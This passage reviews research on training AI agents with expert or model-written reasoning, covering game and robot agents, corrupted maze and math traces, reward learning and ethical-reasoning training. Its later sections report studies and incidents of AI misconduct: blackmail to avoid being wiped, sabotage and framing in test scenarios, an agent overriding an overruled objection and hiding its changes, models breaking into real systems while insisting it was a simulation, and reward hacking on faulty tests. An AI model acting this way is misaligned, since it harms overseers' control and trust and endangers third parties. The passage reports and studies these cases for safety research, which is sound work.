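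### Fifteen hours of annotated play

Robot demonstrations last less than a minute or so, and reasoning may matter more when an agent has to pursue a goal for an hour. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lumine*, trained an agent to play *Genshin Impact*, an open-world adventure game, in three stages:

1. The agent learned from 1,731 hours of people's play, with the screen and the controls but no text.
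2. It learned to follow short instructions from 200 hours of labeled play.
3. It learned from 15 hours of play with about 15,000 written thoughts.

Human annotators wrote the thoughts after the game was played. They watched ten-second clips from 27 recordings of its first chapter, marked the moments when the player seemed to make a decision, and wrote a first-person thought for each. The thoughts are therefore the annotators' reconstructions of the players' reasoning, and nobody checked them against what the players had been thinking.

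Tan and colleagues tested agents on the same first chapter, which they divided into five parts, with three attempts at each. Some agents could see the last 20 frames, about four seconds of play, and others could see only the current frame.

| Agent | Parts completed, current frame only | Parts completed, last 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 2, no thoughts | 1 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After stage 3, with thoughts | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

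The agent without thoughts often left the story for a puzzle or an enemy and never returned to it. The best agent with thoughts finished the chapter in 56 minutes, compared with 78 for people new to the game and 53 for experienced players.

With only 15 attempts, a gap as large as the one between 10 and 14 would turn up about one time in six even if thoughts made no difference. The gap between 1 and 8 is harder to attribute to chance. In both columns, however, the agents with thoughts had also received another 15 hours of training on recordings of the chapter used in the test. None of the four agents trained on those recordings with the thoughts removed, so we can't tell from the table how much the thoughts contributed.

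The two kinds of agent also worked from different instructions. Both started with "Complete the main storyline mission". The agent without thoughts never got another instruction, although its training tasks had lasted from seconds to a few minutes. The agent with thoughts replaced the instruction with a new short-term goal every few seconds, and the software forced it to write one after 100 steps without a new goal. A separate program that supplied short instructions might have had some of the same effect.

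The reasoning transferred to situations without annotations. The agent finished the next two chapters, which the annotators had not covered, in 4.7 hours, compared with 3.6 for experienced players. But it rarely used the game's fast travel and did not heal its characters. Tan and colleagues attribute both habits to the annotated first hour of the game, which contains no examples of fast travel or healing. A small set of expert traces can evidently teach an agent to keep track of a goal, but the agent may also learn to overlook actions the experts had no occasion to take.

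### Labels for groups of steps

An expert's recorded reasons often only name the current stage of the work, such as "now I'll fix the title". *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (Xing, Lin and Lieberman, 2026) tested whether such labels help. The study had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 complete tasks in Google Slides, each with a demonstration in the prompt, and varied the demonstration's format while keeping its actions identical. No model was trained, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning.

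The flat format lists a demonstration of bolding and enlarging a title as seven clicks and keystrokes. The grouped format puts the same seven steps under three labels: select the title, apply bold, and set the font size. A program created the groups by applying fixed rules to the recording, so the labels don't include the user's reason for making the change.

Xing and colleagues wrote 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional, and ran each three times. They counted a task as passed if at least two attempts succeeded.

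| In the prompt | Vague tasks passed | Single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 76.7% (33 of 43) | 102 of 129 |
| Flat log | 86.0% (37 of 43) | 110 of 129 |
| Steps grouped under labels | 90.7% (39 of 43) | 113 of 129 |

On another 42 tasks with precise descriptions, the pass rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every format, including no demonstration. Claude could already do what the descriptions asked, so the log added no useful information.

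Xing and colleagues conclude that developers should group recorded steps under labels. Their results support using demonstrations for vague tasks, since six tasks that failed without a demonstration passed with the grouped format, and none went from pass to fail. The evidence for the labels themselves is much weaker, because all six tasks also passed on every attempt with the flat, unlabeled log.

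Two tasks account for the whole difference between the flat and grouped formats: making a title and subtitle consistent, and making a slide look professional. Claude had passed both three times out of three with no demonstration. The flat log made it fail, apparently because steps for the title and the subtitle ran together, and the group labels mostly restored its performance. Every task in the vague set could be solved without the labels. Adding notes about what should be true before and after each group did not improve results further.

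### When reasoning helps, and when it costs speed or accuracy

In these experiments, reasoning helped most when the agent had to work out something that was not clear from the instruction, its recent observations or its training examples. The full robot descriptions added 34 points with the unfamiliar camera view and 22 with the familiar one. In *Genshin Impact*, the agent that saw only one frame succeeded seven more times with the thoughts than without them. The agent that saw twenty frames succeeded four more times, although it had less room to improve.

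Reasoning added little where plain imitation already worked. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the real arm succeeded at putting a banana or tomato in the left or right bowl 92% of the time with or without reasoning, probably because the demonstrations contain many instructions about left and right. In LeAct's poker experiments, plain imitation did best on the smallest game.

Generating reasoning makes a robot much slower. Zawalski and colleagues' model wrote about 350 tokens per movement with reasoning and 7 without. On the same graphics card, Chen and colleagues' models produced 0.3 to 0.5 movements per second with reasoning and 3 to 4 without. Developers can reduce the delay by updating the plan less often. When Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level part of the reasoning for five steps at a time, their robot ran 24% faster, with no sign of lower success in a small test.

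An agent in a live game has even less time. Tan and colleagues' agent must respond within 200 milliseconds to keep up with the screen. It took 114 milliseconds to begin an action without a new thought and 234 milliseconds with one. The longer delay was tolerable only because the agent wrote thoughts at few of its steps. Delay was also one reason *Game-TARS* did worse in Doom when it thought at every step.

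Reasoning can also make an agent less accurate. The robot that described the scene put a mushroom in a tall cup in 30% of its attempts, while the version that only moved did so in 80%. In the *Genshin Impact* chapter, 8.8% of the better agent's 593 thoughts contained errors, most often descriptions of things that weren't there, followed by incorrect statements that it had already reached a goal.

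Such mistakes can persist because the agent reads its own thoughts at later steps. On a later mission, Tan and colleagues' agent wrongly concluded that it had switched the mission marker back on. It then closed the menu and wandered around the map for about two hours. Hu and Clune saw a similar failure in an early version of Thought Cloning, which was trained only on the solver's correct thoughts. Once that agent wrote a wrong plan, it could follow it for thousands of steps, until the episode ended.

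## Whether the content and author of the reasoning matter

Training on reasoning often improves an agent, but the content of the reasoning may not be the cause. Writing before acting gives a model more computation, a regular format may help it organize an answer, and some text is easier for a model to imitate. Researchers can test these explanations by corrupting the reasoning in the training data, usually leaving the answers intact, and measuring how much worse the trained model performs.

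### Reasoning from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, then a record of a search for a path, then a correct path. The search records came from A\*, a standard algorithm that first explores the squares that look most likely to lie on a short route. For a second dataset, the team shuffled the search records among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but came with the record of a search through a maze with different walls and a different goal.

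The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved.

| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Search records and paths | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Search records from other mazes, and paths | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The irrelevant records raised the score on familiar mazes by about 70 points, as much as the correct ones did. When the team trained models on a more open kind of maze, those trained with irrelevant records scored 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct ones.

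The model could not have learned where the walls were from these records. Extra computation is a more likely explanation, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token and can use the results at later tokens, regardless of what the words mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as carriers of a computation's state, which may differ from their meaning as English. But extra tokens are not always enough, since meaningless tokens before each action lowered the score in the simulated robot tasks of Chen and colleagues. The maze records are much longer than those token sequences and still contain squares and distances in the usual order.

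In a smaller experiment with 50,000 examples, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of records they shuffled. As the share increased, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If that holds for expert traces, a few careless remarks among many accurate ones could do disproportionate damage.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

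Experiments with large pretrained models have had more mixed results. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 mathematical solutions written by QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and often check their work or try a different approach. Li and colleagues altered the solutions in various ways and averaged the trained model's scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

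| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |

Shuffling the reasoning steps removed the entire gain from training, while making most of the digits wrong removed less than half of it. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has little effect. But their own table shows that this doesn't hold when every digit is random. The model then solved almost nothing, presumably because it had learned to write random digits itself.

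The small differences in the table are also uncertain. One of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and three of them account for most of the gap between training on right and wrong answers.

A solution with a wrong final answer may still be mostly sound. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training on thoroughly flawed solutions. They had a 27-billion-parameter model write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with correct ones to train a 2-billion-parameter model. Its best score on 500 competition problems was 23% with only correct solutions, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. It scored 12% before this training. The flawed solutions were about as easy to imitate as the correct ones, judging by the loss at the start of training (0.59 and 0.57), so the drop must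 come from their content.

### Why agents may differ from puzzle solvers

In the maze and mathematics experiments, the prompt contains the whole problem. The mazes also came with correct paths, so a model could learn the task from the paths even if the search records were useless. An action log often provides less information than this. In the shop's refund log, for example, a stated reason may be the only evidence of which rule the staff followed. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, agents were not helped by sentences taken from other rooms, which are much like search records taken from other mazes.

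Pretraining also matters, because a large model has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. A few thousand solutions may mostly teach it to check its work and try another approach, and it can learn those habits from examples with wrong numbers. Li and colleagues got similar results when they updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, which fits this explanation. But pretraining on general text can't teach the model one shop's refund rules.

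An agent also acts before it has finished reasoning, so a mistake can take effect before the agent corrects it, unlike a wrong number in a math solution. An agent that writes "void 1192" and clicks, for example, has already changed the accounts. The content of the reasoning also mattered in LeAct's poker experiments, where explanations picked at random from the same pool gave no advantage.

### Human and model authors

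In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) found that a model learned less about mathematics from experts' written reasoning than from other models'. This is evidence against the idea that experts' reasoning is valuable because experts wrote it. The researchers asked former competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with no training in long reasoning, on these solutions or on solutions from other models, and tested it on 256 recent competition problems with 64 attempts at each.

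| Training solutions | Number | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, fourth version | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Human, fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 7.8–10.0% | 15.6–18.0% |
| Ordinary model | 2,499–4,953 | 11.5–12.3% | 14.5–14.8% |
| Reasoning model (QwQ) | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The volunteers revised their solutions three times. They first added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then worked through simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order a solver might discover them. None of these changes raised average accuracy above the first version's.

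Du and colleagues suggest two reasons why the volunteers' solutions worked less well as training data than QwQ's. The volunteers wrote in different styles, and people usually write up a solution after finding it, so the text leaves out how they found it. When a model edited the solutions, they became more uniform and the student's average accuracy roughly doubled, which supports the point about style. But style can't explain the whole gap. The ordinary model's solutions were uniform and far more numerous, yet the student trained on them did much worse than the one trained on 50 solutions from QwQ.

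The comparison also favored QwQ in ways unrelated to the quality of its reasoning. QwQ and the student came from the same developer, so QwQ's wording was probably closer than the volunteers' to what the student would write. For each problem, the researchers generated 512 solutions with QwQ and selected a correct one of suitable length. The volunteers described their thinking in writing, so the study doesn't show what a model would learn from recordings of people solving problems aloud.

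Chandra and colleagues came closer to separating the author's ideas from their wording. They had a model paraphrase human solutions without adding details, then trained student models of two sizes on each version.

| Training solutions | 2B student | 9B student |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 30% |
| Human, paraphrased by a model | 20% | 37% |
| Model, correct answers | 23% | 34% |
| Model, wrong answers | 19% | 32% |

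The larger student scored highest when trained on human solutions that a model had paraphrased. Gaps of two or three points on 500 problems may be chance, and every score is inflated because it is the best reached at any point in training. The 7-point gain from paraphrasing is more convincing, and paraphrasing also helped all three models the team trained to write code. The smaller student's loss started at 0.86 on the original human solutions and 0.57 on a model's correct solutions, so the human wording was harder to predict.

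These results support ByteDance's practice of having a language model rewrite players' speech, but a developer who also wants an accurate record should keep the original transcript with the paraphrase.

### Learning to reason from rewards

Developers can also let a model find its own way of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek that later appeared in *Nature*, describes a model called R1-Zero that received no examples of reasoning after pretraining. DeepSeek left them out because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but not for the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check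 its work and try alternatives.

This result shows that a strong model can learn to reason about mathematics without human examples of reasoning. It doesn't show that such examples would have held the model back, because the report doesn't compare R1-Zero with the same model trained on them first. Pretraining had also exposed the model to a vast amount of human writing.

Making R1's reasoning more human-like mainly helped the people reading it. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the model meant for general use, the researchers first collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking. They also rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language, which made it slightly less accurate.

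*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's actions to train agents but doesn't require the expert's reasons. At each step of a demonstration, the untrained model proposes an action. If it differs from the expert's, the training program shows the model both actions in random order, and the model reasons about which is better. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the expert's action, whatever reasoning it gives. In the invoice task, the model might choose between voiding 1180 and opening a new invoice form. After this stage, the model learns to imitate the expert in the ordinary way. It is not shown pairs of actions when it is used.

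The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The first two columns are success rates, and the third is an average score out of 100.

| Training | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7% | 28.0% | 21.9 |
| Imitation with model-written reflections | 86.4% | 30.9% | 22.8 |
| Judging actions, then imitation | 89.8% | 32.0% | 32.9 |
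| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 39.5% | 30.5 |
| Judging without reasoning, then both | 94.5% | 38.5% | 28.1 |
| Judging with reasoning, then both | 96.2% | 42.8% | 34.6 |

Practice in judging actions helped the model more than copying reflections, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. Extra training time does not explain the gain, since doubling the amount of imitation left the science score almost unchanged at 22.0. The model had to reason before judging, but it did not need anyone to supply the reasons. When it judged actions without reasoning first, the practice added almost nothing on household tasks and lowered the other two scores.

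The reflections in this comparison came from a model, so the experiment does not test experts' recorded reasoning. The method also leaves the ambiguity of the action log unresolved, because it rewards any rule that produces the expert's actions. An agent that judges every refund by whether the customer is new will choose the expert's action each time and receive the full reward, just like an agent that judges by the size of the order.

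An agent can perform fairly well without recorded reasoning when it has plenty of action data and the screen shows most of what matters, as the *Genshin Impact* agent did before it trained on written thoughts. Reasoning seems to matter more for desktop work, judging by OpenCUA's poor result without it.

### When rewards fail to produce reasoning

Rewards do not reliably teach an agent to reason over many steps. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train small models on simple games, with a space for reasoning before each turn. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. Agents trained without the reasoning space did about as well, solving 20.7% of the puzzles compared with 21.5% for agents trained with it. On puzzles drawn with different symbols, the agents without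 reasoning did better, solving 26.2% compared with 18.8%.

Reasoning did help in a game with a single decision. The model chose between two options named after professions, one riskier than the other. The researchers trained it on "teacher" and "engineer" and tested it on "librarian" and "trader". It chose correctly every time with reasoning and 81% of the time without it.

Wang and colleagues suspect that a single reward at the end of a long task cannot distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error. Some of their agents earned high rewards while describing things that weren't there. The researchers conclude that reasoning will not last in long tasks unless the reward targets it. Most of the models had only half a billion parameters and failed most of the Sokoban puzzles, so larger agents may behave differently.

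A follow-up by an overlapping team found a subtler failure in which the reasoning stays long and varied but no longer depends on the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. An agent might write a different paragraph about planning carefully on every attempt, and any of those paragraphs would suit any puzzle. Developers often monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the text is, but entropy can stay high during this failure. With X for the input and Z for the reasoning,

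H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The left side, H(Z), is the total variety of the reasoning. H(Z | X) is the variety among attempts at the same task, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about which task it belongs to. In template collapse, I(X; Z) falls toward zero while H(Z | X) stays high. To detect this, the team takes a piece of reasoning and calculates how likely the model would be to write it for each of 64 tasks. If the true task scores highest only about one time in 64, the reasoning no longer depends on the task. Across training runs, a measure of this kind correlated at 0.39 with final performance, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative.

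The team traces the collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the reward. The parts of the training objective that keep the text varied and close to the original model's still change the model, but they don't depend on the task. The team therefore trained in each round on the tasks whose rewards varied most across attempts. This improved both performance and the link between reasoning and task in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding, without any reward for the reasoning itself.

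That result weakens the conclusion of the earlier paper, but filtering is unlikely to be a complete solution. The Sokoban agents that gained little from reasoning had already trained with a similar filter. Filtering also requires tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds, and an agent new to a piece of software may not succeed at any.

### Where expert traces can still help

Rewards work best where a program can check the result. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such tasks with those that need judgment, including many in medicine and safety, where the reward depends on someone's criteria. DeepSeek used a second model to score R1's answers to general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could teach R1 to earn high scores without giving better answers. In customer service,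 a program can confirm that a refund went through, but not that it was fair to make an exception. If an expert explains why the exception was fair, the agent can imitate that reasoning and the developer can use it as criteria for judging other cases.

Learning rare cases by trial and error takes many attempts, even when the results can be checked. Suppose one kind of refund request appears once in 1,000 tasks, and the agent handles it correctly in one attempt out of 20. With eight attempts at each task, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The agent would get a success to compare with its failures about once in 3,000 tasks, which is 24,000 attempts. A developer could generate more requests of this kind, but would first have to know that they exist. An expert who pauses over one and says what is odd about it provides that information.

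Training on reasoning from a better source can also let an agent solve problems it otherwise couldn't, even before reinforcement learning begins. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, giving each up to 256 attempts at a problem. The version trained by reinforcement learning solved only problems that the original model could already solve, while a version fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved some that the original couldn't. For small models, according to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), copying a stronger model's reasoning is cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning. The teachers in these comparisons were AI systems, so the case for paying human experts is strongest in work that no available model does well.

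Expert traces meant as a starting point should keep the expert's mistakes. The *Primer* warns that cleaned-up records of success leave out the failed actions, retries and recoveries that an agent could learn from.

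## Demonstrations that give reasons for ethical conduct

Two support workers each refuse to backdate a friend's refund, one because it would be dishonest and the other because the software rejects old dates. Their action logs are the same, but an agent that learns the second reason will backdate refunds as soon as the software allows it. Developers can't demonstrate every temptation an agent may meet, so they want it to learn why an action is right as well as which action to take.

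In the main experiments on demonstrations that give reasons for ethical conduct, language models wrote the reasons, not human experts. In several, the developers give a model extra instructions, have it respond to a request, then delete the instructions and train on the response, so the model has to learn to reason and behave that way without them.

### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early use of this method, in the safety training of the company's o1 models. Most earlier safety training gave models examples of good and bad answers and left them to infer the rules. OpenAI trained o1 on reasoning about the rules themselves, in four steps:

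1. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had learned to be helpful but had received no safety training.
2. It put the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The model reasoned about the rules and answered, and a second model with access to the rules filtered the results.
3. It deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and the answers, so the model had to learn to recall the rules itself.
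4. In reinforcement learning, the second model scored new answers against the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the request, notes that the cipher is probably an attempt to get around its rules, finds the rule on helping people break the law, and refuses. On tests of this kind, o1 resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro without refusing harmless requests more often. Those models differ from o1 in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that a similar method, training a model to reason about each request under written guidelines, improved the model's resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

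### Tests that tempt an agent to misbehave

Written rules are most useful in situations their writers foresaw. In 2025, Anthropic published simulated dilemmas that its models' safety training had not covered. In one, an agent with the goal of serving American interests handles a company's email. It learns from the messages that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The agent can protect itself and its goal by threatening to expose the affair. In two other scenarios, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

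In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models misbehaved in these scenarios and what kind of training would stop it. They concluded that the safety training of the time, mostly chat without tools, had left a gap. In an unfamiliar role, the model fell back on what its pretraining text, including science fiction, suggests an AI would do. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

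The team first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on good conduct in situations much like the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers collected about 10,000 responses, used a language model to remove any in which the assistant chose the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the rest. The average rate of misconduct across the three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

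They then changed how the responses were written. The best version added instructions telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, avoid deception, and leave final decisions to people. The researchers deleted these instructions before training and again removed any response containing misconduct. This time the rate fell to about 3%.

Two of the published samples show the difference. In the sample produced without the instructions, an assistant that inspects ships' propellers reads staff emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival system. It analyzes at length what the rival's success would mean for its own goals, then declines in a sentence or two because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In the sample produced with the instructions, an assistant in a similar position considers whether changing performance data would be falsification,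 notes that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and decides to object openly through the proper channels. Both assistants behave well, but the second response devotes much more of its length to what the assistant owes other people.

### Advice to people with dilemmas of their own

A model trained on scenarios so close to the test may learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore made a dataset in which the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In an example they chose at random, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software take bigger defensive actions without human approval, because attacks now move faster than the analysts. The current rule, adopted after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, requires approval for any action that affects more than 10% of the network. The assistant declines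 to recommend a new threshold. It asks what went wrong in the earlier incident and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
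| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score on a broader assessment of misconduct, which is stronger evidence that it had learned something general.

Most of the benefit depended on the last step of producing the data. A model first wrote each piece of advice under instructions to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Another instance of Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. When the researchers left out this rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely below the untrained model's rate. When they left out an earlier step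 that improved the users' questions, misconduct was only 2%, and the increase over the full process could be chance.

### How much of the gain comes from the reasons

The main comparison, 15% against 3%, does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Instructions to be transparent and to defer to people can change what an assistant does as well as how it explains itself, and the filter checked only that the assistant had avoided the misconduct. The overall quality of the examples may therefore explain the gap. Their number does not, since the results were similar when the team cut each dataset to 8,000 examples. The test of the rewriting step has the same weakness, because the advice probably contained reasons before the rewrite too, and rewriting could improve both the reasons and the advice. A cleaner experiment would keep every action fixed and replace only the explanation.

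The researchers had turned off extended thinking, in which Claude reasons privately before it responds, so the model trained on explanations in the visible response. These explanations are closer to what a worker tells a customer than to the working thoughts that the Visible Thoughts Project tried to collect. They helped even though they are not accurate records of how the model decided, since they leave out the deleted instructions that shaped the decision. The experiment did not test whether a human expert's explanation of an ethical decision would work better or worse.

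Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did keep the demonstrations fixed in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies to express those same cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy expressed a preference for cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese data, like the refund log, fits more than one rule, and the stated reason determined which one the model learned.

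The team then applied the method to tests in which an agent learns that it may be replaced. The documents explained why an AI should accept this, and the fine-tuning that followed used ordinary one-question conversations. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models without the documents, on conversations with written reasoning, as in the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
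|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on the documents did better without reasoning in the conversations than the other models did with it, so the reasoning was not essential. The advantage of training on the documents may shrink as fine-tuning data grows. With up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 trained on reasoning alone caught up with the version also trained on the documents, and both came close to zero.

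Li and colleagues also compared documents based on five bare rules with documents that added either the reasons for each rule or more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct. Reasons were better than subrules at preventing a model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

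Training on documents that give reasons has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories that narrate why an AI character behaves well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result from a similar idea. The company trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents that show AIs choosing well and give their reasons for avoiding the alternative. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to its training data. On more realistic chat tests, it mostly scored about the same as a model trained on stories of AIs choosing badly, although it did better on the blackmail test. On agent tests, neither set of documents made a significant difference on average. The results might differ because OpenAI used general stories about AI, whereas many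 of Anthropic's documents concerned Claude's own principles, or because OpenAI gave the model no safety training afterwards.

### The misconduct that remained

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has a perfect score on the blackmail test, on which Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. The scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence of good conduct, because both models had trained on scenarios resembling the test. In unfamiliar situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the newer kinds of training.

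Later models failed in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of a simulated experiment that would remove an AI model's ability to report on itself. The agent had already objected on ethical grounds, and the project lead had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in 5 and Opus 4.7 in 2. The Claude models told the team each time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its changes in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that provoke failures and tuned this one on particular models, so the counts are not a ranking. The scenario still shows that an agent can have a sincere ethical objection without the authority to act on it, a problem that reasons alone don't solve.

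The most serious failures affected real computer systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into such systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was not. When the investigators edited the record to make the evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

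In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the AI system running the test was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model had first written a reason to think the situation was not real. Practice in giving reasons does not by itself prevent an agent from rationalizing what it was going to do anyway.

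One way Anthropic reduced this habit was by rewarding conduct. It built training environments where a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. A partly trained Mythos 5 averaged 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. More training with a wider set of these environments lowered the average to 2.8. The released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of the environments out of its training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

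### Correct code with reasoning about cheating

If good reasoning can improve a model's conduct, bad reasoning may worsen it, even when it accompanies a good action. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment that reverses the method of *Teaching Claude Why*. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the faulty one. Given instructions that encouraged this kind of cheating, it cheated in 28% of its responses.

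The researchers generated ten attempts at each problem, kept only the honest solutions, and checked them with a language model and by hand. This left 146 examples of correct code, each with the reasoning that came before it. They then deleted the instructions that encouraged cheating and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the examples.

After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. The same examples made it cheat less when the researchers left the instructions in place during training.

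The reasoning is the likely cause. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, it had to find the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a workaround, and decided to write the correct logic first. In another, it planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, then wrote a function that correctly returned the largest. Checking the code would reveal nothing wrong in either example, but the model also trains on the thoughts. Since the instructions have been removed, it learns to have those thoughts when nobody has suggested cheating.

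A competing explanation is that a model's output can carry traces of its tendencies that no reader would notice. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that well-behaved reasoning written by a misaligned model, one with harmful tendencies, can make a model trained on it misaligned too. The researchers expected such traces to work only on the model that had produced them, so they trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less, but every model cheated more than it did after training with the instructions in place. Hidden traces are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The experiment covered only one kind of task and omitted the most direct test, which would have been to train a model on the code without the reasoning.

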